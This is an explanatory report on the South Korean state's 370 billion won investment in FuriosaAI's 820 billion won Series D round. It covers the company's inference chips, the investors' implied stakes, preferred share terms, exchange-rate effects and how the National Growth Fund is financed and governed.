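# South Korean government investment in FuriosaAI's October 2026 Series D round

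## What is FuriosaAI, and why did it need $620 million?

In October 2026 South Korea's National Growth Fund, a state-led programme of loans and investments for strategic industries, put 370 billion won ($280 million) into FuriosaAI, a Seoul company that designs chips for running AI models. The fund was the largest investor in the 820 billion won ($620 million) round, and two state banks, the Korea Development Bank (KDB) and the Export-Import Bank of Korea (Eximbank), also bought shares. The fund's investment bought roughly a tenth of the company. The government wanted FuriosaAI to mass-produce its current chip and develop the next one, and hoped this would build up a domestic AI chip industry, according to Digital Today's *National Growth Fund bets 800 billion won on FuriosaAI* and The Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund to Directly Invest 800 Billion Won in FuriosaAI*.

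### What the company makes

Developers train an AI model by passing huge amounts of text or images through it and adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its output is good enough. Running the trained model is called inference. The numbers stay fixed, and a computer applies them to each user's request. A developer trains a given version once, over weeks or months, but pays for inference every time somebody uses it. FuriosaAI builds chips only for inference, so much of its commercial case depends on the centre of the AI infrastructure market moving from training to inference. 최 (2026), in *정부 'AI 국가대표' 키운다...국민성장펀드, 퓨리오사AI에 8000억 베팅*, reported that Tae Yun-seon, an analyst at the brokerage KB Securities, believes this shift is under way.

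Most AI data centres train and run models on graphics processing units, or GPUs, and Nvidia dominates the supply. Engineers first designed the GPU to draw images by doing many simple calculations at the same time, which also suits AI. It is still fairly general, and the same GPU can train a model, run one or simulate the weather. A neural processing unit, or NPU, is more specialised. Its designers keep the circuits that AI calculations use and leave out much of the rest, hoping to get more answers from each unit of electricity. An NPU is therefore of little use for other work. Its maker also has to supply software that translates customers' models into instructions for an unfamiliar chip.

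FuriosaAI calls its chip design a Tensor Contraction Processor. A tensor is a grid of numbers in any number of dimensions, and contracting two tensors means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is c_ij = Σ_k a_ik b_kj, is the familiar case, and such operations make up most of the arithmetic in a modern AI model. In a post on its 2025 fundraising, FuriosaAI argued that hardware designed around the whole operation gives the compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip, more information about each calculation. The compiler can then schedule the calculation so that less data has to move. This matters because fetching numbers from memory often takes more time and energy than multiplying them.

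The company is "fabless," meaning it designs chips but owns no factory, or fab, to make them. FuriosaAI pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make the chips, which then go to ASUS to be built into server cards, as described in Digital Today's *FuriosaAI begins mass production of second generation AI chip RNGD*. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor, and only a few companies make it. Relying on suppliers spares a startup the many billions of dollars that a modern factory costs, but it also means waiting for those suppliers' capacity behind customers with far more money.

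### From Warboy to RNGD

June Paik (Baek Joon-ho in the Korean press), who had worked at Samsung Electronics and the American chipmaker AMD, co-founded FuriosaAI in 2017 and is its chief executive. In 2021 the company released Warboy, which 최 describes as South Korea's first neural processing unit (NPU) for servers. Its second-generation chip, RNGD (pronounced "renegade"), followed in 2024 and was its first with high-bandwidth memory. Large language models need this memory because the chip has to read much of the model for every word it generates.

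RNGD attracted interest from Meta, the owner of Facebook, in buying the whole company. The two companies had been in talks since the start of 2025, and in March FuriosaAI turned down Meta's offer of $800 million. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Startup FuriosaAI Rejects Meta's $800 Million Offer* (2025) attributed that figure to one unnamed person, and both companies declined to comment. The Korea Times' *FuriosaAI rejects Meta's $800 mil. takeover offer* (2025) gave the same sum, citing industry sources. Korean reports put the offer at about 1.2 trillion won.

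Price does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Capital Brief's *FuriosaAI turns down US$800m bid from Meta* cites a report by the Korean outlet MK that the offer was about 400 billion won above the company's valuation at the time. According to MK, people inside FuriosaAI argued over the price, while Paik objected to other terms. Verdict's *FuriosaAI rejects Meta offer* attributes the rejection to differences over the direction of the business and the make-up of the organisation. These accounts are all second-hand, but FuriosaAI did stay independent. A sale would have left the South Korean state with one fewer domestic chip designer to back.

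To stay independent, FuriosaAI had to find the money elsewhere. In July 2025 it closed a "bridge" round, a smaller fundraising meant to carry a company to its next large one. The round raised $125 million, brought the total since the company's founding to $246 million, and valued it at $735 million, according to Verdict (2025). In January 2026, RNGD went into mass production, and FuriosaAI received the first 4,000 units from TSMC and ASUS, according to a company post in StorageNewsletter's *RNGD Enters Mass Production* (2026).

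### Why the money has to come before the sales

Chip designers spend money for a long time before they earn it, as FuriosaAI did with RNGD. After its engineers finished the design, TSMC made the first samples, which arrived in May 2024. When FuriosaAI presented the chip at the Hot Chips conference that summer, it expected RNGD to be in data centres by early 2025, Converge Digest reported. Mass production began about a year after that target, twenty months after the samples arrived. In the meantime, the company was paying people to test the chip and refine its software, while early units were out on trial and it had little to sell.

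Mass production then adds its own costs. Chips start as wafers, thin discs of silicon on which the factory prints many copies of a design, and each wafer takes months to process. The designer has to commit to wafers, memory and circuit boards well before a customer receives and pays for a working server. Growth widens this gap between spending and income, because a company that wants to double its output must pay for next year's larger batch out of this year's smaller sales. FuriosaAI says it has already secured the memory and factory capacity to make about twice as many chips in 2027 as in 2026, according to *FuriosaAI Series D* (Dina, 2026). Chip companies seldom publish their supply contracts, so outsiders can only guess how much of the $620 million will go to deposits.

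The next design is the other large expense, and it falls due while the present chip is only starting to sell. 전 (2026), in *퓨리오사AI, 3세대 칩에 HBM 12개 탑재...HBM 물량 조달 어떻게?*, reported the plans for it that a FuriosaAI vice-president, Cho Young-jin, presented at an industry conference in September 2026. The company is developing the third-generation chip with the American firm Broadcom, intends to have TSMC make it on its advanced 2-nanometre process, and aims to sell it from 2028. The step up from RNGD is very large:

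| | RNGD | Third generation (planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks of high-bandwidth memory | 2 | 12 |
| Memory capacity | 48 gigabytes | 576 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.5 terabytes a second | 48 terabytes a second |
| Computing speed | 1 petaflops | 32 petaflops |

The new chip has two pieces of silicon at its centre, each nearly 850 square millimetres, close to the largest area a chip-printing machine can expose at once. Pieces that size are expensive because fewer fit on a wafer and a single flaw can spoil more silicon.

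Memory may be harder to get than money. One person in the industry told 전 that high-bandwidth memory was almost unavailable on the market, that even large companies struggled to buy it, and that it was unclear how a startup would get the twelve stacks each chip needs. FuriosaAI replied that the problem would solve itself once the chip succeeded commercially, but the first production run needs memory before that can happen. Choosing Broadcom may help more. FuriosaAI bought a "turnkey" service, in which Broadcom takes a design through to finished chips, and people in the industry believe it accepted the high cost to benefit from Broadcom's hold on factory capacity and memory. 최 put the value of the planned arrangement at more than 200 billion won, which would equal about a quarter of the Series D round, for a chip that will bring in no revenue before 2028.

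A bank would hesitate to lend to FuriosaAI because the company has no factory to offer as security and, as Tae of KB Securities noted in June 2026, it had little revenue and was still making losses. It therefore needs shareholders who can wait for a return, and many such investors in South Korea depend on the state. Samil PwC (2025), PwC's Korean arm, found scepticism about whether new domestic chips other than memory could succeed commercially. It also called for more state finance for fabless startups because the country's venture capital industry already relies heavily on public money. The head of the Financial Services Commission (FSC), the regulator that oversees the National Growth Fund, similarly argues in Digital Today's *FSC steps up sovereign AI drive with advanced industry outreach* that AI companies need "patient capital" because quick results are hard to expect.

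### What the new money is for

In its press release, published by Design & Reuse as *FuriosaAI Secures $620 Million Series D*, FuriosaAI said it would use the money to produce more RNGD chips, strengthen their software, and speed up its third-generation chip. It also promised to scale up RNGD and develop a successor when it raised its 2025 bridge round, which was a fifth the size. Those plans now cost more because RNGD is in mass production and the company has a manufacturing partner to pay for the third-generation chip. FuriosaAI had raised about 340 billion won before this round, by 최's count, so the Series D brought in well over twice as much as all the earlier rounds together.

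*퓨리오사AI, 8200억 시리즈D 투자유치…기업가치 3.8조* (전, 2026) also reports that the company raised far more than it had first planned. That lower target must have been set before May 2026, because when the National Growth Fund's committee approved its investment that month, the plan was already for about 800 billion won, half of it from the state. The overshoot is therefore weak evidence about demand in the last months of the round.

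### How investors put a price on the company

In a funding round, investors buy newly issued shares at an agreed price, so the cash goes to the company rather than to its earlier shareholders. Startups label their main rounds by letter, and Series D usually comes late, when a company has a product and may be considering a stock market listing. 최 describes FuriosaAI's Series D as a pre-listing investment.

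Every funding round has a pre-money valuation, which is what the company is worth before the investment, and a post-money valuation, which includes the new money. Suppose the owners of a company with 80 shares agree with a new investor that it is worth $80 million before the round, or $1 million per share. The investor pays $20 million for 20 new shares. The company now has 100 shares and a post-money valuation of $100 million, so the investor owns 20% of it. Dividing the $20 million by the pre-money valuation would wrongly give 25%.

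In FuriosaAI's bridge round, investors put in 170 billion won at a pre-money valuation of 830 billion, Wowtale (2025) reported, for a post-money valuation of 1 trillion. Both valuations are below the 1.2 trillion won that Meta had reportedly offered four months earlier, though buyers usually pay more for control of a company than for a small share. The Series D pre-money valuation was about 3 trillion won, and the 820 billion of new money raised it to about 3.8 trillion, or $2.9 billion.

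Dina, following Bloomberg, writes that the company's valuation quadrupled in a year. That is right if you compare post-money valuations, but part of the rise is the new cash itself. Somebody who already held shares after the bridge round has seen a threefold gain, from 1 trillion won then to 3 trillion just before the new money arrived. That gain is on paper. The $2.9 billion valuation is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares, not an amount anyone has paid for FuriosaAI.

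That multiplication treats every share as equal, but venture investors commonly buy preferred shares, which carry rights that the founders' ordinary shares lack. Suppose the invented company does badly and sells for $40 million. With ordinary shares, the investor would receive 20%, or $8 million. With preferred shares that entitle the holder to its money back first, the investor would receive its full $20 million, and the other owners would divide the rest. If the company instead sells for $500 million, the investor converts to ordinary shares and receives 20%, or $100 million.

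South Korean startups often issue redeemable convertible preferred shares (RCPS), which the holder can convert into ordinary shares or, under set conditions, require the company to buy back. The buy-back right is worth little if the company has spent its cash. Neither 전 nor 최 says which class of share FuriosaAI sold in this round, so the valuation shows what the state paid but not how well its money would be protected if the company failed.

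## Which state bodies invested, and how large is their stake?

Three state bodies bought shares in FuriosaAI's Series D: the National Growth Fund, KDB and Eximbank. Together they paid 420 billion won, just over half the money raised, for about 11% of the company. KDB and another state bank had also bought shares in earlier rounds. If they still hold those shares, the state's total stake is about 15%, perhaps more.

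### What each investor paid

The National Growth Fund invested 370 billion won, or 45% of the 820 billion won round. At the post-money valuation of 3.8 trillion won, that gave it 9.7% of the company (370/3,800). FuriosaAI announced amounts but no percentages, so both percentages are calculated.

The table below does the same for everyone else. The won figures for the fund and for existing shareholders come from 전, and KDB's comes from the plan Digital Today reported in May. FuriosaAI gave most of the other amounts in dollars in its press release, carried by Design & Reuse. A "≈" marks a sum that is either a remainder or converted at 1,323 won to the dollar, the rate implied by the round's two totals.

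| Investor | Won (billions) | Dollars (millions) | Share of the round | Implied share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Growth Fund | 370 | 280 | 45.1% | 9.7% |
| KDB | 30 | 22 | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Eximbank | 20 | ≈15 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| *These three together* | *420* | *≈317* | *51.2%* | *11.1%* |
| United Asset Management Company (UAMCO) | ≈40 | 30 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Existing shareholders other than KDB | 140 | 103 | 17.1% | 3.7% |
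| Foreign investors | ≈145 | 110 | 17.7% | 3.8% |
| Hanwha Asset Management and unnamed investors | ≈75 | ≈60 | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| *Whole round* | *820* | *620* | *100%* | *21.6%* |

The table subtracts KDB's 30 billion won from the 170 billion won that existing investors put in, because 전 names KDB as one of them. According to FuriosaAI's release, existing shareholders contributed $125 million and KDB invested "an additional $22 million", which might sound like a separate sum and lead to counting KDB twice.

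Rounding makes little difference to the result. A valuation of "about 3.8 trillion" won could mean anything from 3.75 to 3.85 trillion, which would put the fund's stake between 9.6% and 9.9%. The calculation also assumes that everyone paid the same price per share. South Korean law requires a company to publish a notice when it sells new shares to investors of its choice, and FuriosaAI (2026) published two such notices covering the summer and autumn. Together they allow for up to 424,817 new shares at 1,699,449 won (nearly $1,300) each, or 722 billion won. At that price, a valuation of 3.8 trillion won implies about 2.24 million shares, and 370 billion won would buy about 218,000 shares.

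The notices don't account for 98 billion won of the round. FuriosaAI may have issued more shares under another notice, or some investors may have bought existing shares from earlier shareholders. Investors often get existing shares at a discount, but that would hardly change the fund's stake. If the fund had spent the whole 98 billion won on existing shares at 20% below the price of the new ones, it would own 10.4% of FuriosaAI.

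The 3.8 trillion won valuation may include any shares promised to employees but not yet issued, since investors often count these. If so, the state owns a slightly larger percentage of the existing shares than the table shows.

### What the state already owned

KDB has been a major investor in FuriosaAI since its Series A, according to Asia Economy's *300 Billion to Be Injected*. How much it paid in the earliest rounds is unclear. In the 2025 bridge round, Wowtale reported, KDB invested 30 billion won, the state-owned Industrial Bank of Korea (IBK) 10 billion, and IBK's securities and venture capital affiliates another 11 billion. At a post-money valuation of 1 trillion won, that 51 billion won of state money bought 5.1% of the company.

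The Series D diluted those holdings from 5.1% to 4.0%, because the new shares make up 21.6% of the company's total. Of that 4.0%, KDB holds 2.4 points and the Industrial Bank of Korea and its affiliates hold 1.6. Together with the 11.1% from the Series D, this gives the state about 15%.

That figure assumes that neither bank has sold any shares. It excludes whatever KDB bought before 2025 and still owns, which could raise the total by several percentage points. It also excludes indirect holdings, such as any stake from the 14 billion won that Asia Economy says FuriosaAI received in 2021 from the Ion Philos Fund, which was created under an earlier policy programme called the New Deal Fund.

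Paik, FuriosaAI's founder and chief executive, held 18.4% of the company in February 2025, according to KED Global's *Meta in talks to acquire Korean fabless chip startup FuriosaAI*. If Paik has not bought or sold shares since, the bridge round reduced that stake to 15.3% and the Series D reduced it to about 12%. The state's combined stake is therefore probably larger than Paik's, although the National Growth Fund's alone is smaller. The fund may not be the largest institutional shareholder, because the venture capital firm DSC Investment has bought shares in every round since 2017 and its present stake is unknown.

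### Should KDB Capital and UAMCO count as the state?

Two other investors in the round have links to state banks. One is KDB Capital, a subsidiary of KDB. It was one of FuriosaAI's three original investors, along with the internet company Naver and DSC Investment, and all three bought shares again in the Series D. When the National Growth Fund's committee approved its investment in May, Digital Today listed KDB Capital among the private investors who were to supply the other half of the money, although KDB Capital belongs to a state bank.

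FuriosaAI has not disclosed how much KDB Capital paid. KDB Capital's contribution is part of the 140 billion won that existing shareholders other than KDB provided, a group that also includes at least Naver, DSC Investment, Nextrans and Kakao Investment. Every 10 billion won from KDB Capital would add 1.2 percentage points to the state's share of the round and about a quarter of a percentage point to the state's stake in the company.

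UAMCO is harder to classify because its owners include both state and commercial banks. South Korean banks set it up to buy their bad loans. It committed $30 million, about 40 billion won, which made it the largest new domestic investor after the National Growth Fund. Counting all of that as public money would raise the state's total to 460 billion won, or 56% of the round and 12.1% of the company. Because the state owns only part of UAMCO, its actual share lies between these figures and those that exclude UAMCO.

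Some of the remaining money is not attributed to a named investor. In *FuriosaAI raises $620 million for RNGD*, Peddie (2026) added up the release's three headline categories: $280 million from the National Growth Fund, $110 million from foreign investors and $125 million from existing shareholders. These total $515 million, which leaves $105 million of the round. UAMCO contributed $30 million of that, and Eximbank about $15 million. The other $60 million or so came from Hanwha Asset Management, a private firm, and any new investors that FuriosaAI did not name.

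Digital Today's list of expected investors in the May plan included Korea Investment Partners and Woori Financial Group, but neither appears in the October release. They may have supplied part of the $60 million that came from unnamed investors, or they may have dropped out. Unless the unnamed investors include a large public one, the state supplied between 51% and 60% of the round.

### How the result compares with the May plan

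The round was planned at 800 billion won, which some coverage in May misreported as the National Growth Fund's investment alone. Digital Today reported that 370 billion won was to come from the Advanced Strategic Industries Fund, the public half of the National Growth Fund, and 30 billion from KDB. Private investors were to provide the other 400 billion.

The round closed in October at 820 billion won. The National Growth Fund and KDB invested exactly what they had planned, and Eximbank, which was not on the May list, added 20 billion won. On these rounded figures, the total increase since May equals Eximbank's contribution. The remaining 400 billion won matches the target for private investors, but only if KDB Capital and UAMCO are counted among them.

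The mix of private investors may also have changed. Asia Economy reported in April that FuriosaAI had confirmed about 400 billion won of private demand within South Korea. Foreign investors ultimately supplied about 145 billion of the round's 400 billion won in private money, so domestic investors outside the three state bodies provided only about 255 billion. The published amounts fit either of two explanations. Some of the April demand may have fallen away, or FuriosaAI may have turned some of it down to make room for foreign shareholders such as Cisco Investments, which could help it find customers abroad.

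In April, people in the financial sector expected the National Growth Fund and KDB to invest about 300 billion won together. A month later, the figure had risen to 400 billion won.

### Why Eximbank could buy shares

Eximbank finances foreign trade, mostly through loans and guarantees, and had never before invested directly in a startup. Until this summer, the law let the bank buy shares only in companies to which it had already provided a loan or a guarantee (문, 2026, *수은, 퓨리오사AI에 200억 직접투자...첫 벤처기업 지분투자*). That made investing in a startup like FuriosaAI nearly impossible, because the startup would struggle to get a loan first.

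An amendment to the bank's governing law removed that condition when it took full effect on 24 June 2026. Six days later, Eximbank announced it would invest 20 billion won in FuriosaAI. The timing suggests the bank had prepared the deal while it waited for the new rules.

The amendment also lets Eximbank exceed its previous limit of 15% of a company's voting shares when it invests directly in startups and small businesses. This did not affect the FuriosaAI investment, in which 20 billion won bought about 0.5% of the company. A third change lets the bank invest in more kinds of funds, including venture capital partnerships.

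Earlier in 2026, Eximbank invested through a fund in Rebellions, FuriosaAI's main domestic rival in AI chips. Its investment in FuriosaAI is about one-eighteenth the size of the National Growth Fund's, but it brings in another public institution that can now buy stakes in young technology companies without lending to them first.

### What kind of shares, and with what rights?

Eximbank said it was buying redeemable convertible preferred shares (RCPS), which South Korean startups often issue. The National Growth Fund almost certainly holds the same kind. FuriosaAI published two notices, both for "Class 6" RCPS, covering up to 722 billion of the 820 billion won raised. If the company sold every share in the notices, only 98 billion won of the round could have gone into anything else, so at least 272 billion of the fund's 370 billion won bought RCPS.

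Earlier deals also suggest that the state investors took RCPS. The National Growth Fund's first direct investment was 250 billion won for Rebellions in March 2026, and the Financial Services Commission announced then that the fund would take RCPS, according to Asia Economy's *National Growth Fund Makes Direct Investment of 250 Billion Won*. KDB has used RCPS for its investments in FuriosaAI since the Series A, Asia Economy also reported. The Rebellions deal was structured much like FuriosaAI's Series D. KDB was to add 50 billion won and private investors 300 billion, so public money made up exactly half. Digital Today put the pre-money valuation at about 2.7 trillion won, which would give the fund 7.6% of Rebellions (250 billion of 3.3 trillion won), somewhat less than its stake in FuriosaAI.

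The value of RCPS depends on terms that FuriosaAI has not announced. Its notices give the number of shares, the price and the payment dates, but not the date from which holders can ask for their money back or the interest the company would owe on it. They also do not show whether holders of Class 6 shares would be paid before other shareholders if somebody buys FuriosaAI or it closes down.

Also missing is the conversion ratio, which is the number of ordinary shares the holder receives for each preferred share. It usually starts at one, but many South Korean contracts raise it if the company later sells shares at a lower price. If FuriosaAI listed on the stock market at half the Series D price and the ratio rose to two, the fund would receive about 436,000 ordinary shares instead of 218,000. Its percentage of the company would rise as the company's value fell, diluting the founders and anyone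 else without the same protection. The fund's stake is therefore 9.7% at today's price, but it could eventually be larger.

Neither the release nor the notices mention a seat on FuriosaAI's board for the National Growth Fund, or a right to veto decisions. This is only weak evidence that it has neither, because venture investors normally put such rights in private contracts. They often insist on approving any new share issue or a sale of the business, and an investor that supplies 45% of a round is in a strong position to ask for such rights.

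A veto would matter most if a foreign company tried to buy FuriosaAI, as Meta did in 2025. The state could not stop a merger with its votes alone. Under South Korean company law, a merger needs two thirds of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting, so opponents need more than a third to block it. Even if all the preferred shares carry votes, the state's stake of about 15% is less than half of that. It would need allies, such as Paik, or a contractual right to refuse. Much of the reason for backing a domestic chipmaker is to keep it in South Korean hands, and whether the government can do that depends on a contract it has not made public.

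### How much of the $620 million comes from the exchange rate?

The exchange rate affects the headline dollar figure but not the size of the stake, because the investment and the valuation are both in won. When Eximbank announced its investment on 30 June, TXF's *Kexim invests KRW20bn in FuriosaAI* (2026) converted the 20 billion won to $12.88 million, a rate of about 1,553 won to the dollar. By the end of October, FuriosaAI's announcement implied a rate of about 1,323, which means the won had gained 17% against the dollar in four months.

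The effect on the published figures is large:

| | Won | Dollars at the June rate | Dollars at the October rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Growth Fund's investment | 370 billion | $238 million | $280 million |
| Whole round | 820 billion | $528 million | $620 million |
| Post-money valuation | 3.8 trillion | $2.4 billion | $2.9 billion |

About $92 million of the $620 million therefore comes from the won's recovery. The round exceeded the May plan by only 20 billion won, or $15 million at the October rate, so most of its growth in dollars over the summer came from the exchange rate.

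Changes in the exchange rate, by contrast, explain very little of the rise in FuriosaAI's valuation since 2025. The post-money valuation rose 3.8 times in won and 3.9 times in dollars. By the company's conversion, the won stood at about 1,360 to the dollar at the time of the bridge round, which is close to the October 2026 rate.

A stronger won can still help FuriosaAI, which has to pay foreign suppliers such as TSMC and Broadcom, but how much it helped depends on when the money arrived. The company collected the money in instalments, and the payment dates in its notices run from 8 July to 30 October, the day after it announced that the round was complete. If it changed the won it received in July into dollars at once, at roughly the June rate, it would have got about 15% fewer dollars than the October figures suggest. The notices do not show who paid on which date, so the National Growth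 Fund's $280 million is best read as the late-October value of its 370 billion won, not as the number of dollars FuriosaAI had to spend.

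## How does the National Growth Fund work, and how did it come to invest in FuriosaAI?

The National Growth Fund is a five-year programme to put 150 trillion won (about $113 billion) into industries that the South Korean government considers strategic. A public fund called the Advanced Strategic Industries Fund borrows half of the money with a government guarantee. The government expects banks, pension funds, companies and ordinary savers to supply the rest as projects come up. FuriosaAI's 370 billion won came from the public fund.

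### From cheap loans to buying shares

The programme began as a loan scheme for chipmakers. In 2024 many people in South Korea doubted that the country's semiconductor companies, including Samsung Electronics, were competitive, and the government had KDB offer the industry 17 trillion won in loans over three years at the lowest rates in the market. Kim Ki-tae, the FSC official who designed those loans and later the National Growth Fund, recalled in The Asia Business Daily's *From Low-Interest Semiconductor Loans to a 150 Trillion Won Fund* that some people had wanted direct subsidies. Kim said the government could not afford large subsidies, and that low-interest loans cut companies' costs with much less public spending.

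Loans suit companies that have factories to pledge as collateral and sales to repay the debt. In March 2025 the government announced a broader fund of up to 50 trillion won that could also give guarantees and take stakes in businesses. According to *SOUTH KOREAN GOVERNMENT ANNOUNCES 「PLAN TO ESTABLISH HIGH-TECH STRATEGIC INDUSTRY FUND」* (2025), a summary by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, the fund would invest through private managers or set up joint companies with the businesses it supported. In the example given, a joint company would build a large factory, and the fund would hold non-voting shares in that company. The later purchase of FuriosaAI's shares bore little resemblance to these plans.

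The fund's legal basis is an amendment to the Korea Development Bank Act, which the ruling and opposition parties sponsored together and the National Assembly passed on 27 August 2025. The amendment created the Advanced Strategic Industries Fund inside KDB and raised the limit on government capital in the bank from 30 trillion to 45 trillion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *50 Trillion Won Advanced Industry Fund to Be Established*. The plan then was for 50 trillion won of public money and a total of more than 100 trillion. Within two weeks, the government of President Lee Jae-myung, who had taken office in June, raised the public half to 75 trillion and the total to 150 trillion. The FSC launched the programme on 11 December.

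Kim said large direct investments were added because earlier policy funds had spread their money too thinly. Under programmes such as the New Deal Fund, the government and KDB supplied seed money to private managers, who raised the rest and chose the companies, so officials had little say over where the money went. The managers cared most about returns and getting their money back, so they made small, short-term investments averaging 5 to 6 billion won each. The National Growth Fund's purchase of FuriosaAI shares is more than sixty times that size.

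### Who lends the public money, and who would bear a loss?

The Advanced Strategic Industries Fund raises most of its money by selling bonds. The government guarantees them, so buyers accept interest rates close to those on government debt. The National Assembly had to approve the guarantee as well as the law. KDB contributes enough of its own money to cover the interest on the bonds, under the plan in the Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025).

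KDB's contribution is especially useful when the fund buys shares in a startup. FuriosaAI is still making losses and is unlikely to pay dividends for years, while bondholders expect interest from the start. If the fund paid 3% a year on the 370 billion won, KDB would have to cover 11.1 billion won a year in interest, or 55.5 billion over five years. If the fund then sold its shares for what it had paid, it could repay its bondholders in full and appear to have broken even, but state-owned KDB would still be 55.5 billion won worse off.

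If FuriosaAI failed, the fund would have to repay the bonds from its other investments and loans. If those fell short, the government would have to pay under its guarantee. Borrowing this way keeps most of the cost out of the annual budget unless the government has to make good on the guarantee, but taxpayers carry the risk.

The programme also has a small amount of budget money, 1 trillion won in 2026, which the government places in a "subordinated" position, meaning that it absorbs losses before other investors do. In one of the programme's products for savers, for example, the government adds 120 billion won to 600 billion from the public, so the product can lose a sixth of its value before the savers lose any money.

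The government has considered using the public money in direct investments the same way. In April 2026 the Financial Services Commission announced in *High-tech Industry Investment Worth KRW50 Trillion-plus Planned for Five Years* (2026) that the public portion would be subordinated in projects that are high-risk or need patient capital.

In FuriosaAI's Series D, the state seems to share any losses with the other investors rather than taking them first. The company's share notices cover up to 722 billion won of a single class of preferred shares, and the three state bodies invested only 420 billion. If FuriosaAI sold all of those shares, other investors must have bought at least 302 billion won's worth. Shares of the same class normally rank equally, though a separate contract could still put the state behind the other investors.

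### How the government brings in private money

The FSC describes private participation as voluntary, but it has changed the rules for banks to encourage it. Banks must finance part of every investment with their shareholders' money, and regulators set that share using a "risk weight" for each type of investment. The FSC cut the weight for policy funds that meet certain conditions from 400% to 100%. With a capital requirement of 8%, a bank putting 100 billion won into such a fund would need 8 billion won of shareholders' money instead of 32 billion. The FSC also reduced the liability that financial institutions face when they take part in the programme's investments and loans. An investment in a chip startup isn't secured by a house, as a mortgage is, so a banker who approves one may have to explain a total loss.

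In November 2025 the country's five major financial groups signed an agreement with KDB to cooperate on investment in strategic industries, according to the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Chairman attends MOU signing and signboard unveiling event* (2025). The FSC regulates these groups and also oversees the programme that relies on their money. They may well expect good returns, but they also have a reason to stay on good terms with their regulator, so their participation is weaker evidence of a project's quality than investment by an investor without that tie.

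On 15 July 2026 the FSC presented President Lee with a plan to enlarge the programme from 150 trillion to 200 trillion won. 박 and 김 (2026) reported in *국민성장펀드 50조 늘려 200조… 우주항공 등 미래전략산업도 지원* that the yearly target would rise from 30 trillion to 40 trillion won, and the amount for direct investment from 3 trillion to as much as 5 trillion. FuriosaAI already had its approval by then, so the expansion did not pay for its Series D, but it leaves more room for similar purchases, including any later investment in FuriosaAI.

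### The four channels and the running total

The programme distributes money through four channels. The planned sizes below come from the Financial Services Commission's *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025), which predates the July expansion. The approvals come from *국민성장펀드 7.2조 블라인드 자금 결성…중소·중견기업 투자 탄력* (전, 2026), an article from the news agency News1.

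| Channel | How it works | Five-year plan (trillion won) | Approved by end of November 2026 (trillion won) | Approved as share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct investment | The programme buys shares in a chosen company or project | 15 | 3.69 | 25% |
| Investment through funds | Fund managers choose the companies | 35 | 9.76 | 28% |
| Infrastructure finance | Investment in and loans to projects such as data centres and industrial complexes | 50 | 8.31 | 17% |
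| Cheap loans | Loans at about 2% interest for large facilities and research | 50 | 10.61 | 21% |
| *Total* | | *150* | *32.37* | *22%* |

The total passed the 2026 target of 30 trillion won a month early. Only days before, after a committee meeting on 26 November, it had stood at 28.3 trillion won (도, 2026, *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인*). Most of the difference probably comes from 17 investment funds that finished raising money by the end of the month. They collected 7.2 trillion won, nearly twice their target. Professional managers pick the companies in these funds, and no government committee approves each purchase. FuriosaAI's money came through the direct channel, so a committee had to approve the company by name.

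The 32.37 trillion won includes private money. The largest approval on 26 November was 2.2 trillion won for a company that Hyundai Motor Group had set up to buy GPUs. 도's breakdown of that sum includes 225 billion won from Hyundai's own affiliates and 763 billion from private lenders, so about 45% came from outside the public fund. The FSC appears to include outside money in its totals for startup investments too. By April 2026 its total for the chip company Rebellions was 640 billion won, although the Advanced Strategic Industries Fund had approved only 250 billion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Okwon Visits FuriosaAI*.

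The total probably includes FuriosaAI's whole planned round of 800 billion won, which would be more than a fifth of all direct investment approved so far. The same way of counting may explain why some newspapers reported in May that the fund alone would invest 800 billion won. An FSC official told The Asia Business Daily that the committee had approved a direct investment of about that size, but did not separate the state's money from other investors'.

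### A product for savers, and a fund for AI?

Newspapers sometimes use the programme's name for a much smaller product that banks and brokerages sell to ordinary savers. The headline *'7200억' 2차 국민성장펀드 30일 출시⋯최대 1800만원 소득공제* (도, 2026), for example, uses "second National Growth Fund" for the second batch of this product, worth 720 billion won. The first batch went on sale in May 2026, and savers bought all 600 billion won of it within five business days, according to *출시 닷새 만에 6000억 '완판'…국민참여성장펀드, 3분기 또 나온다* (한, 2026).

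Together the two batches total about 1.3 trillion won, or 4% of everything approved by the end of November and less than 1% of the original 150 trillion. Savers who buy the product cannot withdraw their money for five years, but they get tax breaks and the first-loss protection described above. In the second batch, three fund managers collect the money and spread it across ten smaller funds, which must put at least 30% into unlisted companies and certain technology companies on the KOSDAQ stock market. The 370 billion won did not come from funds like these, though they could in principle buy FuriosaAI shares.

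The National Growth Fund's remit is much wider than expanding the country's AI computing infrastructure, which ZDNet Korea gave as its purpose when reporting the close of FuriosaAI's round. The FSC's original list also covers semiconductors, biotechnology, vaccines, robots, hydrogen, batteries, displays, cars and defence. At the meeting that approved FuriosaAI's investment, the committee also approved a 300 billion won loan for vaccine development and production, and 220 billion won for a plant making battery materials, Digital Today reported. In November it agreed to lend Korean Air 1.1 trillion won for a research centre and the expansion of a drone factory.

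AI-related companies had received more than 8 trillion won in investment and other finance by the end of November, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026). That is about a quarter of all approvals. The FSC plans more than 10 trillion won for AI in 2027, out of a programme-wide target of 40 trillion, so AI's share would stay roughly the same.

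FuriosaAI is a poor fit for the programme's aim of putting at least 40% of its money into regions outside greater Seoul, because the company has its headquarters in Gangnam, one of the capital's richest districts. Kim called the 40% target very challenging because the country's advanced industries are concentrated around Seoul.

### Who decides?

The FSC oversees the programme. KDB manages the public fund and houses the secretariat, which does the administrative work. A separate team at the FSC, which includes officials on loan from ten ministries, handles policy. A meeting of ministers, chaired by the deputy prime minister, coordinates the departments involved.

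A strategy committee of officials and outside experts gets much of the publicity because it discusses the large projects the government wants to support, but it only gives advice and has no vote on individual investments. Those go through an investment deliberation committee and then a fund management deliberation committee.

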